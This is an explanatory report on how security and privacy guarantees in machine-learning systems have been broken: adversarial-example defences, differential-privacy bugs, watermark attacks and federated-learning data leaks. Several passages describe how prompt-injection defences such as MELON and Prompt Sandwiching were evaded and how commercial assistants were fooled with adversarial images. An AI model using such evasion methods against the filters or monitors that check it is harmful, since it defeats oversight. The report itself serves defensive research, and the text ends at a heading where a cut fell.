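# How often safety guarantees built into machine-learning systems have later been broken

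## What counts as a guarantee by design, and what counts as a break

A guarantee by design is a claim that a system is safe because of how its engineers built it, rather than because it has behaved well so far. In machine learning, designers have promised, for example, that private data never leaves a phone, that nobody can strip the watermark from a generated image, that a model no longer holds knowledge its developers erased, and that a filter will catch malicious instructions. Other researchers then try to show that these promises fail, and often succeed.

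A recent example is Sabre, a defence accepted for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main computer security conferences. Sabre cleans up an image before passing it to a classifier, to protect the classifier against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Its authors reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024) showed in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that changing one line of their evaluation code reduced accuracy under attack to 0%.

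The bug was in the evaluation code. An attacker normally uses the classifier's gradient, which shows how its error would change with each pixel, to decide how to alter an image. The code replaced the true gradient of Sabre's cleaning step with a crude estimate, so the attacks had poor information about which alterations would work. Carlini removed the replacement. Three more versions of Sabre followed, and his accompanying paper, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), describes how he broke each with an equally small change, which for the last version was adding a minus sign in front of one setting of the attack.

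### Three kinds of claim

Guarantees by design differ a great deal in what supports them. At the strong end is a mathematical proof under stated assumptions. The standard example is differential privacy, a property of procedures that compute something from data about people. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set A of possible outputs. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, in the definition that Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) give in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, if for every such pair and every A

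P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ.

With ε at 0.21 and a negligible δ, one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.23. Engineers achieve this by calculating the most a single record can change the result, called the sensitivity, and adding random noise in proportion to it. The bound applies to the output itself, so it holds against every attacker who works from that output, including one with a method nobody has thought of yet.

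Other designers base a guarantee on a computational problem that they believe is hard. *InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way for several parties, such as hospitals, to train a shared model without showing each other their private images. The method blends each private image with several others and randomly flips the signs of the pixel values. Its designers argued that recovering the original image would require solving such a problem. Cryptographers often use arguments of this kind successfully, but they work only if a successful attack would require solving the hard problem. Later that year, *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated practical attacks, and InstaHide's designers conceded in a footnote added to their paper that its security analysis might need revision.

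Even when the link is tight, whether a guarantee holds in practice can depend on the size of the keys and codes. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, promised that no efficient adversary could tell a watermarked image from an ordinary one. "Efficient" here refers to how an attacker's work grows as the designer lengthens the keys and codes, so the theorem can be true while the lengths in actual use are far too short. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, attacked the code underlying that watermark at sizes that fit real models. They could detect a watermark in about 2^22 operations, roughly four million, where the usual target in cryptography is 2^128.

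The weakest claims are supported only by tests, and a defence of this kind is called an empirical defence. Sabre's designers, for example, had a reason to think that cleaning the image would help, but their evidence was that known attacks had failed. Such tests can be wrong, and simple arithmetic can sometimes show it. The Sabre paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against an attacker who may change every pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, and no classifier can then identify the correct digit, out of ten, more than about 10% of the time.

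### Threat models and what the attacker knows

No defence holds against an attacker who can do anything. For example, an attacker who can rewrite the classifier's internal numbers does not need adversarial examples. Designers therefore state a threat model, which sets the limits on an attacker's knowledge, access and resources within which the guarantee should hold. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For an image classifier, the goal might be any wrong label or a particular one. Capabilities are usually defined by how much the attacker may change the input, such as by at most 0.3 per pixel. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker has the whole model, to "black-box", where the attacker can only send it inputs and see the outputs.

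Without these limits, a claim is of little use, because either no experiment could contradict it or almost any would. The limits can be useful even if they are unrealistic. Carlini and his co-authors concede that real attackers seldom confine themselves to small changes in pixel values, but they argue that a model which fails against small changes will almost certainly also fail against attackers with fewer restrictions.

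The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security researchers now apply this principle by default to defences of all kinds. The principle allows secrets, but Carlini and colleagues ask that the defender be able to replace a secret easily if it leaks, and that an attacker be unable to work it out by querying the system. A fixed random number added to every output fails the second condition, because anyone who knows the correct output can subtract it from the actual output to find the number.

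MELON, a defence for language models, shows how much the principle can matter. It targets prompt injection, in which someone diverts a model from its user's task by hiding instructions in material the model reads. MELON runs the model once with the user's request and once with a bland request to summarise. If both runs lead to the same action, the action probably came from the material, and MELON raises an alarm. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automated search with no information about the defence got past it 76% of the time, and 95% of the time when given MELON's paper and code. The successful attack added a line telling any system that was summarising to ignore the hidden instructions, so the second run didn't produce the same action and MELON raised no alarm.

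### Why old attacks say little about new defences

The second MELON attack was adaptive, meaning that the attacker designed it with knowledge of the particular defence. Researchers in this field put little weight on other kinds of test, because a defence can stop a standard attack without making the classifier more robust. The usual image attack, for example, repeatedly computes the gradient, shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error, and pulls the result back within the permitted amount of change. A designer can stop this procedure just by making the gradient uninformative.

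Sabre's third version rounded the inputs to its cleaning network to one of eight levels. A rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient was zero and the standard attack made no progress. Accuracy under attack appeared to be 90% on CIFAR-10. Carlini switched the rounding off while he searched for adversarial images, switched it back on to check them, and found an accuracy of 0%. The adversarial images had existed all along, but the standard attack could not find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) had described this effect six years before Sabre appeared.

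The same thing happens with language models, although they have no direct equivalent of the pixel gradient. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of it. Nasr and colleagues measured an attack success rate of about 1% with the fixed list of injections in a public benchmark, and over 95% with their adaptive search. One successful injection presented the malicious task as a step that had to come before the user's task, so repeating the user's request did not help. Public lists contain attacks that worked on earlier systems, and designers of new defences have usually read them.

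Researchers have used the word "adaptive" in different ways. Sabre's authors told Carlini that they had taken it to mean choosing the strongest attack for each image from a fixed set, and had left attacks tailored to Sabre for future work. In the field's ordinary usage, though, an attack is adaptive only if it is tailored to the defence being tested, so reusing an attack designed for another defence without changing it does not count. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found this mistake to be common among the thirteen defences they re-tested.

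### Four outcomes that people call a break

Attackers announce that they have "broken" a system in at least four different situations, and any count of failures depends on keeping these apart.

In a full break, an attacker who stays within the threat model leaves the system no better protected than an undefended one. Sabre's first version was fully broken. This report counts that version and its later repairs as one failed claim, because counting repeated repairs separately could add three more failures to the total.

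A partial break leaves some protection, but less than the designers promised. Carlini's second attack on Sabre was a partial break on MNIST. By then the defence turned every pixel fully black or fully white, and the attack succeeded on 21% of images. Most attacks still failed, but in work from 2017, turning pixels black or white without the rest of Sabre had held attackers to 13%. Partial breaks count as breaks here because the promised level of protection did not hold. This report marks them separately so that readers interested only in total breaks can exclude them. Tramèr and colleagues used the same standard, aiming to show that the published accuracy was too high without having to reduce it to zero.

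A guarantee has a failed assumption when it holds as stated but depends on something that is false in use. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) examined a training program that was claimed to be differentially private with ε = 0.21. They trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one mislabelled image, then used each model's error on that image to guess which group it came from. Their test correctly picked out 4,922 models trained with the image and wrongly picked out 174 trained without it, a ratio of about 28, when the claimed ε allowed about 1.23. Even after a very cautious allowance for chance, ε had to be above 2.79. The cause was a bug that divided the sensitivity by the number of examples in each training batch, 4,096, so the program added only 1/4,096 of the noise it needed.

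Slips like this are common. Cebere and colleagues found 13 violations in an audit of 12 open-source privacy libraries. Hardware and arithmetic can also break a proven guarantee. In *Guarantees in Security*, Böhme (2024) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. Four years after researchers proved that it kept secrets confidential, the Spectre attack recovered secrets from tiny differences in running time, which the proof did not cover. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes adversarial examples inside a radius that a proof had certified as free of them. They occurred because of the way computers round numbers.

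Failed assumptions are counted separately from breaks. The distinction makes no difference to a person whose record leaks, but it matters for judging the method, because a programmer can correct a wrong divisor but not a false theorem. The category has to be limited, or the designer of any broken defence could claim to have assumed that attackers would use only the attacks in the paper. An assumption qualifies only if the designers stated it or if every proof of that type depends on it, as with the assumption that the code matches the algorithm. Key lengths that turn out to be too short are a failed assumption if the designers proved only how security grows with key length. If they promised protection for a particular working system, a successful attack on that system is a break.

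An attack outside the stated threat model does not count as a break here, though it does show how narrow a true guarantee can be. Suppose designers promise robustness to changes of total size 1.5 or less, measured as straight-line distance. An attacker who measures size differently and succeeds with a change that exceeds this limit has learned something useful about the system but, as Carlini and colleagues insist, has not broken the defence. The literature does not always follow this rule. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) lists the "Shadow Attack" as breaking certified defences, although it makes changes that people cannot see but that are larger than the certificate covers.

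Designers and attackers sometimes disagree about what counts as a break. Sabre's authors said attacks that don't use gradients fell outside their threat model. Carlini answered that an attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them. He is right, because a threat model that allows a strong attacker also allows every weaker one. The authors also told him privately that they had meant Sabre to resist only the specific attacks in their paper. They did not state that limit in the paper, and a claim should be judged by the threat model published with it.

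### Unequal burdens of proof

An attacker needs only one success, which anyone can check by running the classifier on the altered images. The defender has to show that no attack within the threat model works, and no amount of testing can establish that. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has slightly less than a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, but an attacker searches for it instead of sampling at random.

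Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that people can observe that a system is insecure but can never observe that it is secure. A proof can cover all attackers at once, but only by assuming limits on what they can do. If one of those assumptions is wrong, a successful attack will sooner or later expose it. Herley adds that nothing exposes the opposite error, which is calling a system insecure when it is not. He had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, and no number of further quiet years would refute someone who called it insecure. A break therefore shows that a design was insufficient, but not that whatever its critics recommend instead is necessary.

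A claim that nobody had broken when the count was made cannot be counted as a success. It is a censored case, because its time-to-break, the time from publication to the first public break, is known only to exceed its present age. Survival is stronger evidence the harder people have tried to break the claim, and some claims survive because nobody has tried.

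## Defences against adversarial examples

Researchers have written thousands of papers on how to make adversarial examples, which are altered inputs, and how to defend against them. Three times between 2017 and 2020, a small group re-tested a batch of published defences, and almost all of them failed. One method held up, and its designers had claimed less for it than most of their rivals had claimed for theirs.

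### How an attacker finds an adversarial example

A classifier's loss L is a number that is small when the classifier gives an image x its correct label y and large when it does not. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps them fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel.

The attacker also has to stay within the threat model. Most designers use a max-norm limit, which means that no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount ε:

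max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε, taken over all pixels i.

The usual ε for the handwritten digits of MNIST is 0.3. A black pixel at 0.0 can become as bright as 0.3 and a white one at 1.0 as dark as 0.7, and people can still read the digit. For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the usual ε is 8/255, or about 0.03, a change people hardly notice.

The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeats one step many times:

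xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so each step moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount α, and Proj keeps the result within the limit. Such tiny changes can fool a classifier because they add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If the loss is roughly linear over so short a distance, moving each number by ε in whichever direction increases the loss raises it by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of all 3,072 slopes.

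### The grey image

The max-norm limit makes it possible to refute some claims without running an attack, as in the flat-grey argument against Sabre, the defence that Carlini broke in 2024 by changing one line of code. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so every pixel is within 0.5 of mid-grey, and an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every test image the same flat grey. If there are ten equally common classes, any answer the classifier gives will then be right one time in ten. The true accuracy of any such classifier at this limit is therefore at most 10%, and a better attack may push it lower.

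Other defence papers have reported results similar to Sabre's figure of over 60%. Tramèr and colleagues found a figure of nearly 40% at the same limit in a paper on error-correcting codes, which had presented its falling accuracy curve as evidence that the robustness was genuine. Carlini found a paper at the 2023 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy that reported attackers succeeding only about 30% of the time with ε = 2.5, although an ε of 1 already lets an attacker swap any picture for any other.

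An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so if measured accuracy is higher under attack than without one, the evaluation is flawed. Sabre's designers reported 94% accuracy under attack and 83% without one.

### Ten detectors, 2017

By 2017 several designers had given up on classifying altered images correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers of this kind. Their attack searches for the smallest change that works, by minimising

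‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′).

The first term is the squared distance from the original image. The second is a penalty that stays high until the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, and the constant c balances the two. To fool a detector at the same time, Carlini and Wagner rewrote the penalty to cover it. Where the detector was a separate network, for instance, they joined it to the classifier, treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class, and attacked the combination as an ordinary classifier.

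Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they tested. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. One detector caught 98.5% of altered digit images when the attack was not designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to evade that detector, every attempt succeeded, and the images needed only about 10% more change.

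Another detector, based on the observation that altered digits differ statistically from real ones, turned out to depend on a quirk of MNIST. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to pixels at the edges of the images, which are almost always pure black in MNIST and which a carelessly designed attack brightens slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to fool one detector failed because the penalty they chose varied too widely for any value of c to suit it. The detector still caught 60% of the altered images, so a designer who stopped testing there would have reported that it worked.

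### Obfuscated gradients, 2018

The next defences did seem to resist strong gradient attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design kept the attacker from computing a useful gradient. The researchers broke six of these defences completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly, leaving it with 55% accuracy on handwritten digits.

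Selection of easy targets is less of a concern here than in the other two samples, because this one includes every paper that qualified. One of the seven failures is doubtful, however, because the paper described a way of recognising adversarial examples, and its authors told the attackers that they had not intended it as a defence. Excluding it would leave six failures out of eight.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. To get the gradient for the original pixel, the attacker multiplies the slope of the classifier by the slope of the encoding. But the encoding is a step function, like the rounding in Sabre's third version, so its slope is zero between steps and undefined where it jumps. The product is therefore useless to the attacker, and the attack cannot make progress.

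The remedy is to run the real defence forwards and a substitute backwards. Suppose a defence passes the image through a cleaning step g before the classifier f. The attacker computes f(g(x)) exactly as the defence does, and so sees the true prediction. Only when working out the gradient does the attacker replace g with a smooth function that behaves much like it. For a cleaning step the substitute can simply be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1:

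∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x).

Each step then goes slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack still finds its way. The designer is in a bind here. A cleaning step has to return something close to the original picture, or the classifier would fail on ordinary images, and the closer it comes, the better the identity function stands in for it. For thermometer encoding the attackers put a ramp in place of each stair. The designers had reported 50% accuracy for the encoding alone, and it fell to 0%. (The substitute does harm where the true gradient is available and informative, which is how Sabre's evaluation went wrong.)

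Some other defences used randomness to obscure the gradient. One randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw helped little with the next. The defence kept 32.8% accuracy against its designers' best attack, and they dismissed an attack over many more draws as "computationally impossible". Athalye and his co-authors reduced its accuracy to 0.0% by averaging the gradient over a sample of draws at each step of their attack.

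A third group of defences passed the image through a long computation, which made gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large. PixelDefend, for example, used an image-generating model to move each picture towards more probable ones. Its designers thought an attack through the whole system was impractical and reported 46% accuracy under attack. A later attack treated the PixelDefend step as leaving the image unchanged when it computed gradients, and reduced accuracy to 9%.

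A designer can often spot the problem from existing results. Something is wrong if an attack that takes one large step works better than one that takes many small steps, if random guessing finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed, or if an attacker allowed unlimited changes still fails sometimes. Attacks made without access to the model should also do worse than attacks made with it. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training failed that test in its own paper, where its accuracy was 80% against an attacker who had the model and 67% against images prepared on a different model.

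### Thirteen more, 2020

Two years later Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas, leaving out any they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen. They reported on every defence they selected. By then nearly all designers tested their own defences with adaptive attacks, so these should have been harder to break.

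All thirteen defences did worse than their designers had reported, and most gave no protection at all. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results. Without their confirmation, readers might wonder how far the findings depend on the judgement of Carlini, who was an author of all three re-evaluations.

The attacks used no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had used. One defence combined several networks trained to disagree, and its designers reported 48% accuracy after attacks of ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%, and adding several random starting points cut it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and works back towards the original, reduced it to zero. Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately made its gradients useless,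 although the 2018 paper had explained two years earlier why this fails.

The table gives results from the 2018 and 2020 re-evaluations for defences all tested on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of about 8/255.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as its designers reported | Accuracy after the re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
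| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference, with adversarial training | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (one of two versions) | 55% | 37% |
| Adversarial training alone | 46% | 47% |

Every defence in the table that kept more than 10% included adversarial training, and none of them did better than adversarial training alone. Mixup inference, which blends the input with other pictures, scored within two points of the same network without the blending. Thermometer encoding and ME-Net, which deletes pixels at random and reconstructs them, did worse than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues explain that adversarial training teaches a network to resist the attack used in training. If another part of the defence weakens that attack, the network is unprepared for a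 stronger one.

ME-Net and asymmetrical adversarial training are best counted as partially broken, since both still gave some protection. Even without adversarial training, ME-Net kept about 15% accuracy under attack, where an ordinary network would be near zero.

### What survived: attacking the model while training it

The last row of the table belongs to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the goal of a robust classifier as a single formula:

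min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the network's internal numbers, δ is a change to the image within the limit, and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner part represents an attacker looking for the most damaging change, and the outer part represents a designer looking for a network that limits the damage from even that change.

The training program takes a batch of images, runs projected gradient descent on each to find an alteration that the current network handles badly, and then adjusts the network to classify the altered images correctly. It repeats this with new attacks throughout training. Earlier versions of this method made the altered images with a single large gradient step, and the resulting networks often failed against stronger attacks.

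Adversarial training is an empirical defence, although Mądry and colleagues wrote of "guaranteed" robustness. If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss tiny, no permitted change could fool the network. Projected gradient descent finds a good alteration, but not necessarily the worst one. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments to show that it comes close. They started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were all similar, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better.

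The adversarial training defence came with modest claims of 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 89% on MNIST, and its designers published their networks and invited others to attack them. Athalye and his co-authors could not reduce its CIFAR-10 accuracy below the claimed figure. The other ICLR 2018 paper that they failed to refute used a variant of the same method and claimed just 16% accuracy at half the usual limit on the size of an attacker's changes. An adversarially trained network is an ordinary network with different weights, so it has no gradient trick for an attacker to undo. However, Athalye and his co-authors note that training against changes bounded in max norm gives only limited robustness to changes bounded by another measure of size.

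### Standard tests and the price of robustness

Researchers now compare robust classifiers mostly on *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. With a common test, designers can less easily make a defence look strong by attacking it weakly, but the test can't replace adaptive attacks. AutoAttack had been tried on four of the thirteen defences from 2020, and it only partly broke two of those four, which Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. The leaderboard's maintainers therefore invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

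*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust model on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in just ten classes, classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.3% under AutoAttack. An attacker limited to changes of at most 8/255 can therefore defeat it on about a quarter of images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, 30 robust models averaged 47% accuracy under attack, even though the limit on changes was half as large.

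Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models with conventionally trained ones, using the same network design where possible and a similar one otherwise. The robust models' accuracy on unaltered images was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Designers rarely report this comparison, though it may well decide whether a company whose customers mostly send ordinary pictures uses a robust model.

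In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate that running a ten-step attack inside the training loop makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. They reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, up from a previous best of 71%, by training on 300 million synthetic images. They also trained many smaller models to see how robustness grows with computing power. Extrapolating from these, they estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

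That forecast assumes the training methods of 2024, so a better method could prove it wrong. It has held so far, as the highest figure has risen by little more than a point since then.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that classifiers' accuracy on adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images will level off near 90%. Their small study with human volunteers suggests that the remaining errors come from a flaw in the test. The volunteers also labelled only about 90% of the altered images correctly, and the attack had changed the others so much that the original label no longer fitted. A fair target for a classifier on this test is therefore about 90%.

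### Whether defences have improved

Testing has improved. The share of new defences whose designers tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, found that only three of thirteen papers had not tried one. But the defences still failed in much the same way. Several papers included long arguments that their results did not come from broken gradients, but all of those results did.

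Carlini blames the difficulty of the work, a shortage of expert reviewers and designers' incentives. Each big machine-learning conference was receiving 50 to 100 defence papers, so some went to reviewers who had never tested a defence. A designer who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish.

He had not changed his mind by 2022. In the slides of *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, he complained that researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. He contrasted this with cryptography, where researchers had arrived at AES, a cipher he called "basically perfect", in less than six years. The comparison is a little unfair, because the designers of a cipher may choose any function that scrambles well, while a classifier has to match human perception, and nobody can write down exactly what that requires.

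There is still a case that defences have improved. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 46% in 2017 to 75% on a harder test, which closes roughly two thirds of the gap if the fair ceiling is about 90%. Designers know the warning signs, and a leaderboard applies the same attacks to every defence. Carlini said the result that had surprised him most was certified robustness on ImageNet, which rests on proof. However, nearly all of the gain in tested accuracy comes from refining one method from 2017, and the many other ideas have added little that lasted.

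Little of this work has reached the models that people use. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial assistants, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using only techniques at least a decade old. They altered pictures by running plain projected gradient descent on freely available image-recognition models, then sent the pictures to the assistants, whose internals they could not access. In hundreds of attempts to make an assistant mistake one person for another, or accept an image its filters should have rejected, they succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the task and the model. These results don't count as a break, since nobody had promised that the assistants would resist such pictures.

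## Federated learning and disguised training data

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with its owners, who may be millions of phone users or a few hospitals. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with typed messages and photo collections in mind. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of the devices. Each device computes how to change the model to fit its own data better and sends back only that update. The server averages the updates, adjusts the model and starts the next round. In the simplest version, the update is a gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each model parameter.

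The privacy argument for federated learning was that the raw data never leaves the device. An update cannot contain more information than the data behind it, and McMahan and colleagues expected it to contain much less. But they wrote that users must still place some trust in the server, and they described a leak in a footnote. In a simple model with separate parameters for each word, the gradient is non-zero only for words the user has typed, so the update reveals which words those are. They expected denser networks to be harder to attack, "though attacks are still possible". Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, report a stronger, long-standing belief that gradients are safe to share, which attackers set out to test.

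### Dividing one gradient by another

Take a single artificial neuron with two inputs. It computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights and b is its bias. Let e be the error, meaning the slope of the loss L with respect to z. Then

∂L/∂w₁ = e·x₁, ∂L/∂w₂ = e·x₂, ∂L/∂b = e.

Each weight gradient is the error times an input, and the bias gradient is the error alone. Suppose the private record on a phone is (2, 5) and the error is 0.3. The server receives the gradients 0.6, 1.5 and 0.3. It can divide the first two by the third to recover the record, (2, 5).

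Combining records gives some protection. If the phone adds a second record, (4, 1) with an error of 0.1, and sends the totals, the server receives 1.0, 1.6 and 0.4. Dividing the first two numbers by the third now gives 2.5 and 4, a weighted average that matches neither record.

Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, proved that a server can recover a single input in this way from any network of fully connected layers, where each neuron receives every value from the previous layer, as long as some error reaches each layer. Most image classifiers instead start by sliding small filters across the picture. Each filter's gradient mixes contributions from every position, so division no longer returns the image.

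### Searching for an image with the right gradient

Zhu and colleagues got round this by searching. The server knows the model, so it can compute the gradient that any picture would produce. It starts with random noise x′ and a random label y′, and adjusts both to minimise

‖∇W(x′, y′) − ∇W‖²,

where ∇W is the gradient the victim sent. As the two gradients come to match, the noise turns into the private image. The method recovered digits, small photographs and faces almost pixel for pixel. On BERT, a language model, it turned strings of random words into nearly exact sentences from a conference website within 30 steps.

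These experiments favoured the attacker. The networks had random weights, as they would before training, and Zhu and colleagues had replaced some of the networks' components with smoother ones so that the search would work. The batches contained at most eight images.

Geiping and colleagues managed without most of this help. They reasoned that the length of a gradient mainly reflects how far training has progressed, while its direction carries information about the image. They therefore compared only directions, minimising

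1 − cos(∇W(x′), ∇W) + α·TV(x′).

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and TV penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours natural-looking pictures. The search produced recognisable ImageNet photographs from a trained 152-layer network. Success depended heavily on the picture. Two photographs of fish came out clearly, but one of a black swan revealed almost nothing. A few images were recoverable even when the gradient was averaged over 100 images. The server in these experiments was "honest but curious", meaning it followed the protocol and only analysed what it received.

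Zhu and colleagues found that adding enough noise to stop their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76% to about 45%. Deleting more than a fifth of the gradient's entries also stopped it, and defences of this second type reduced accuracy only slightly. Wu, Chen and colleagues later broke them in *Learning To Invert* (2022) with a simple adaptive attack, which trained a network on other data to reconstruct images and text from the remaining entries.

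### Servers that tamper with the model

Geiping and colleagues remarked that the attack becomes "near-trivial" if the server doesn't have to follow the protocol. A malicious server can send out a model whose gradients make user data easy to recover. Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Robbing the Fed*, did this with a small change to the model's architecture and obtained verbatim copies of user data even from large batches.

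Their attack inserts a fully connected layer in which each neuron responds to records where some property, such as brightness, exceeds a different threshold. If two neurons respond to the same records except for one, subtracting their gradients isolates that record, and division recovers it. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, object that the server needs to know in advance how the property varies among users, and that ordinary vision models do not begin with a layer of this kind.

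### Secure aggregation and how attackers evaded it

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that gives the server the sum of the users' updates, which is all it needs, while hiding the individual updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol in which each pair of users agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds to their update and the other subtracts. For example, Ann's update is 7, Ben's is 4, and arithmetic wraps round at 100. If they agree on a mask of 20, Ann sends 27 and Ben sends 84, which is 4 − 20 after wrapping round. Either number looks random by itself, but together they make 111, which wraps round to 11, the correct sum.

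Phones often lose their connection halfway, and then the masks don't cancel. Each user therefore splits the secret that generates her masks into shares and distributes them, so that the remaining users can rebuild it if she drops out. But a dishonest server could pretend that she had dropped out, collect the shares and unmask her update. To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues added a second mask to every update. The other users will release their shares for one mask or the other, but never both. The protocol withstands a server that lies about who has dropped out and can also read the memory of some users' devices, provided that rebuilding a secret takes shares from more than four fifths of all users. Bonawitz and colleagues left servers that misbehave in arbitrary ways to a later version of the paper.

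Pasquini and colleagues evaded the protection without removing the masks. Each user computes an update from the model the server sends, and nothing forces the server to send everyone the same model. It can send its target the real model and everyone else a rigged model that gives a gradient of zero on any data. The sum of all the updates then equals the target's gradient. Adding users doesn't prevent the attack, which would work even against a perfect aggregation protocol. In a subtler version, the server changes as few as two of the model's millions of parameters to find out whether the target's data has a particular property, such as containing a certain record.

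This counts as a failed assumption, because proofs of secure aggregation assume that nobody can tamper with honest users' inputs, and in federated learning the server can. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends verifying that all users have received the same model. A server that tampers with everyone's model in the same way would still pass, so users also need to inspect the model itself. In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), Carletti, Foggia and colleagues propose checks that take little computation and can run on a user's device. The checks look for improbable patterns in the weights and odd behaviour of the loss and gradients. They report that these checks detect tampering effectively, including by recent attacks that their designers had called stealthy.

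### Does the threat survive in modern systems?

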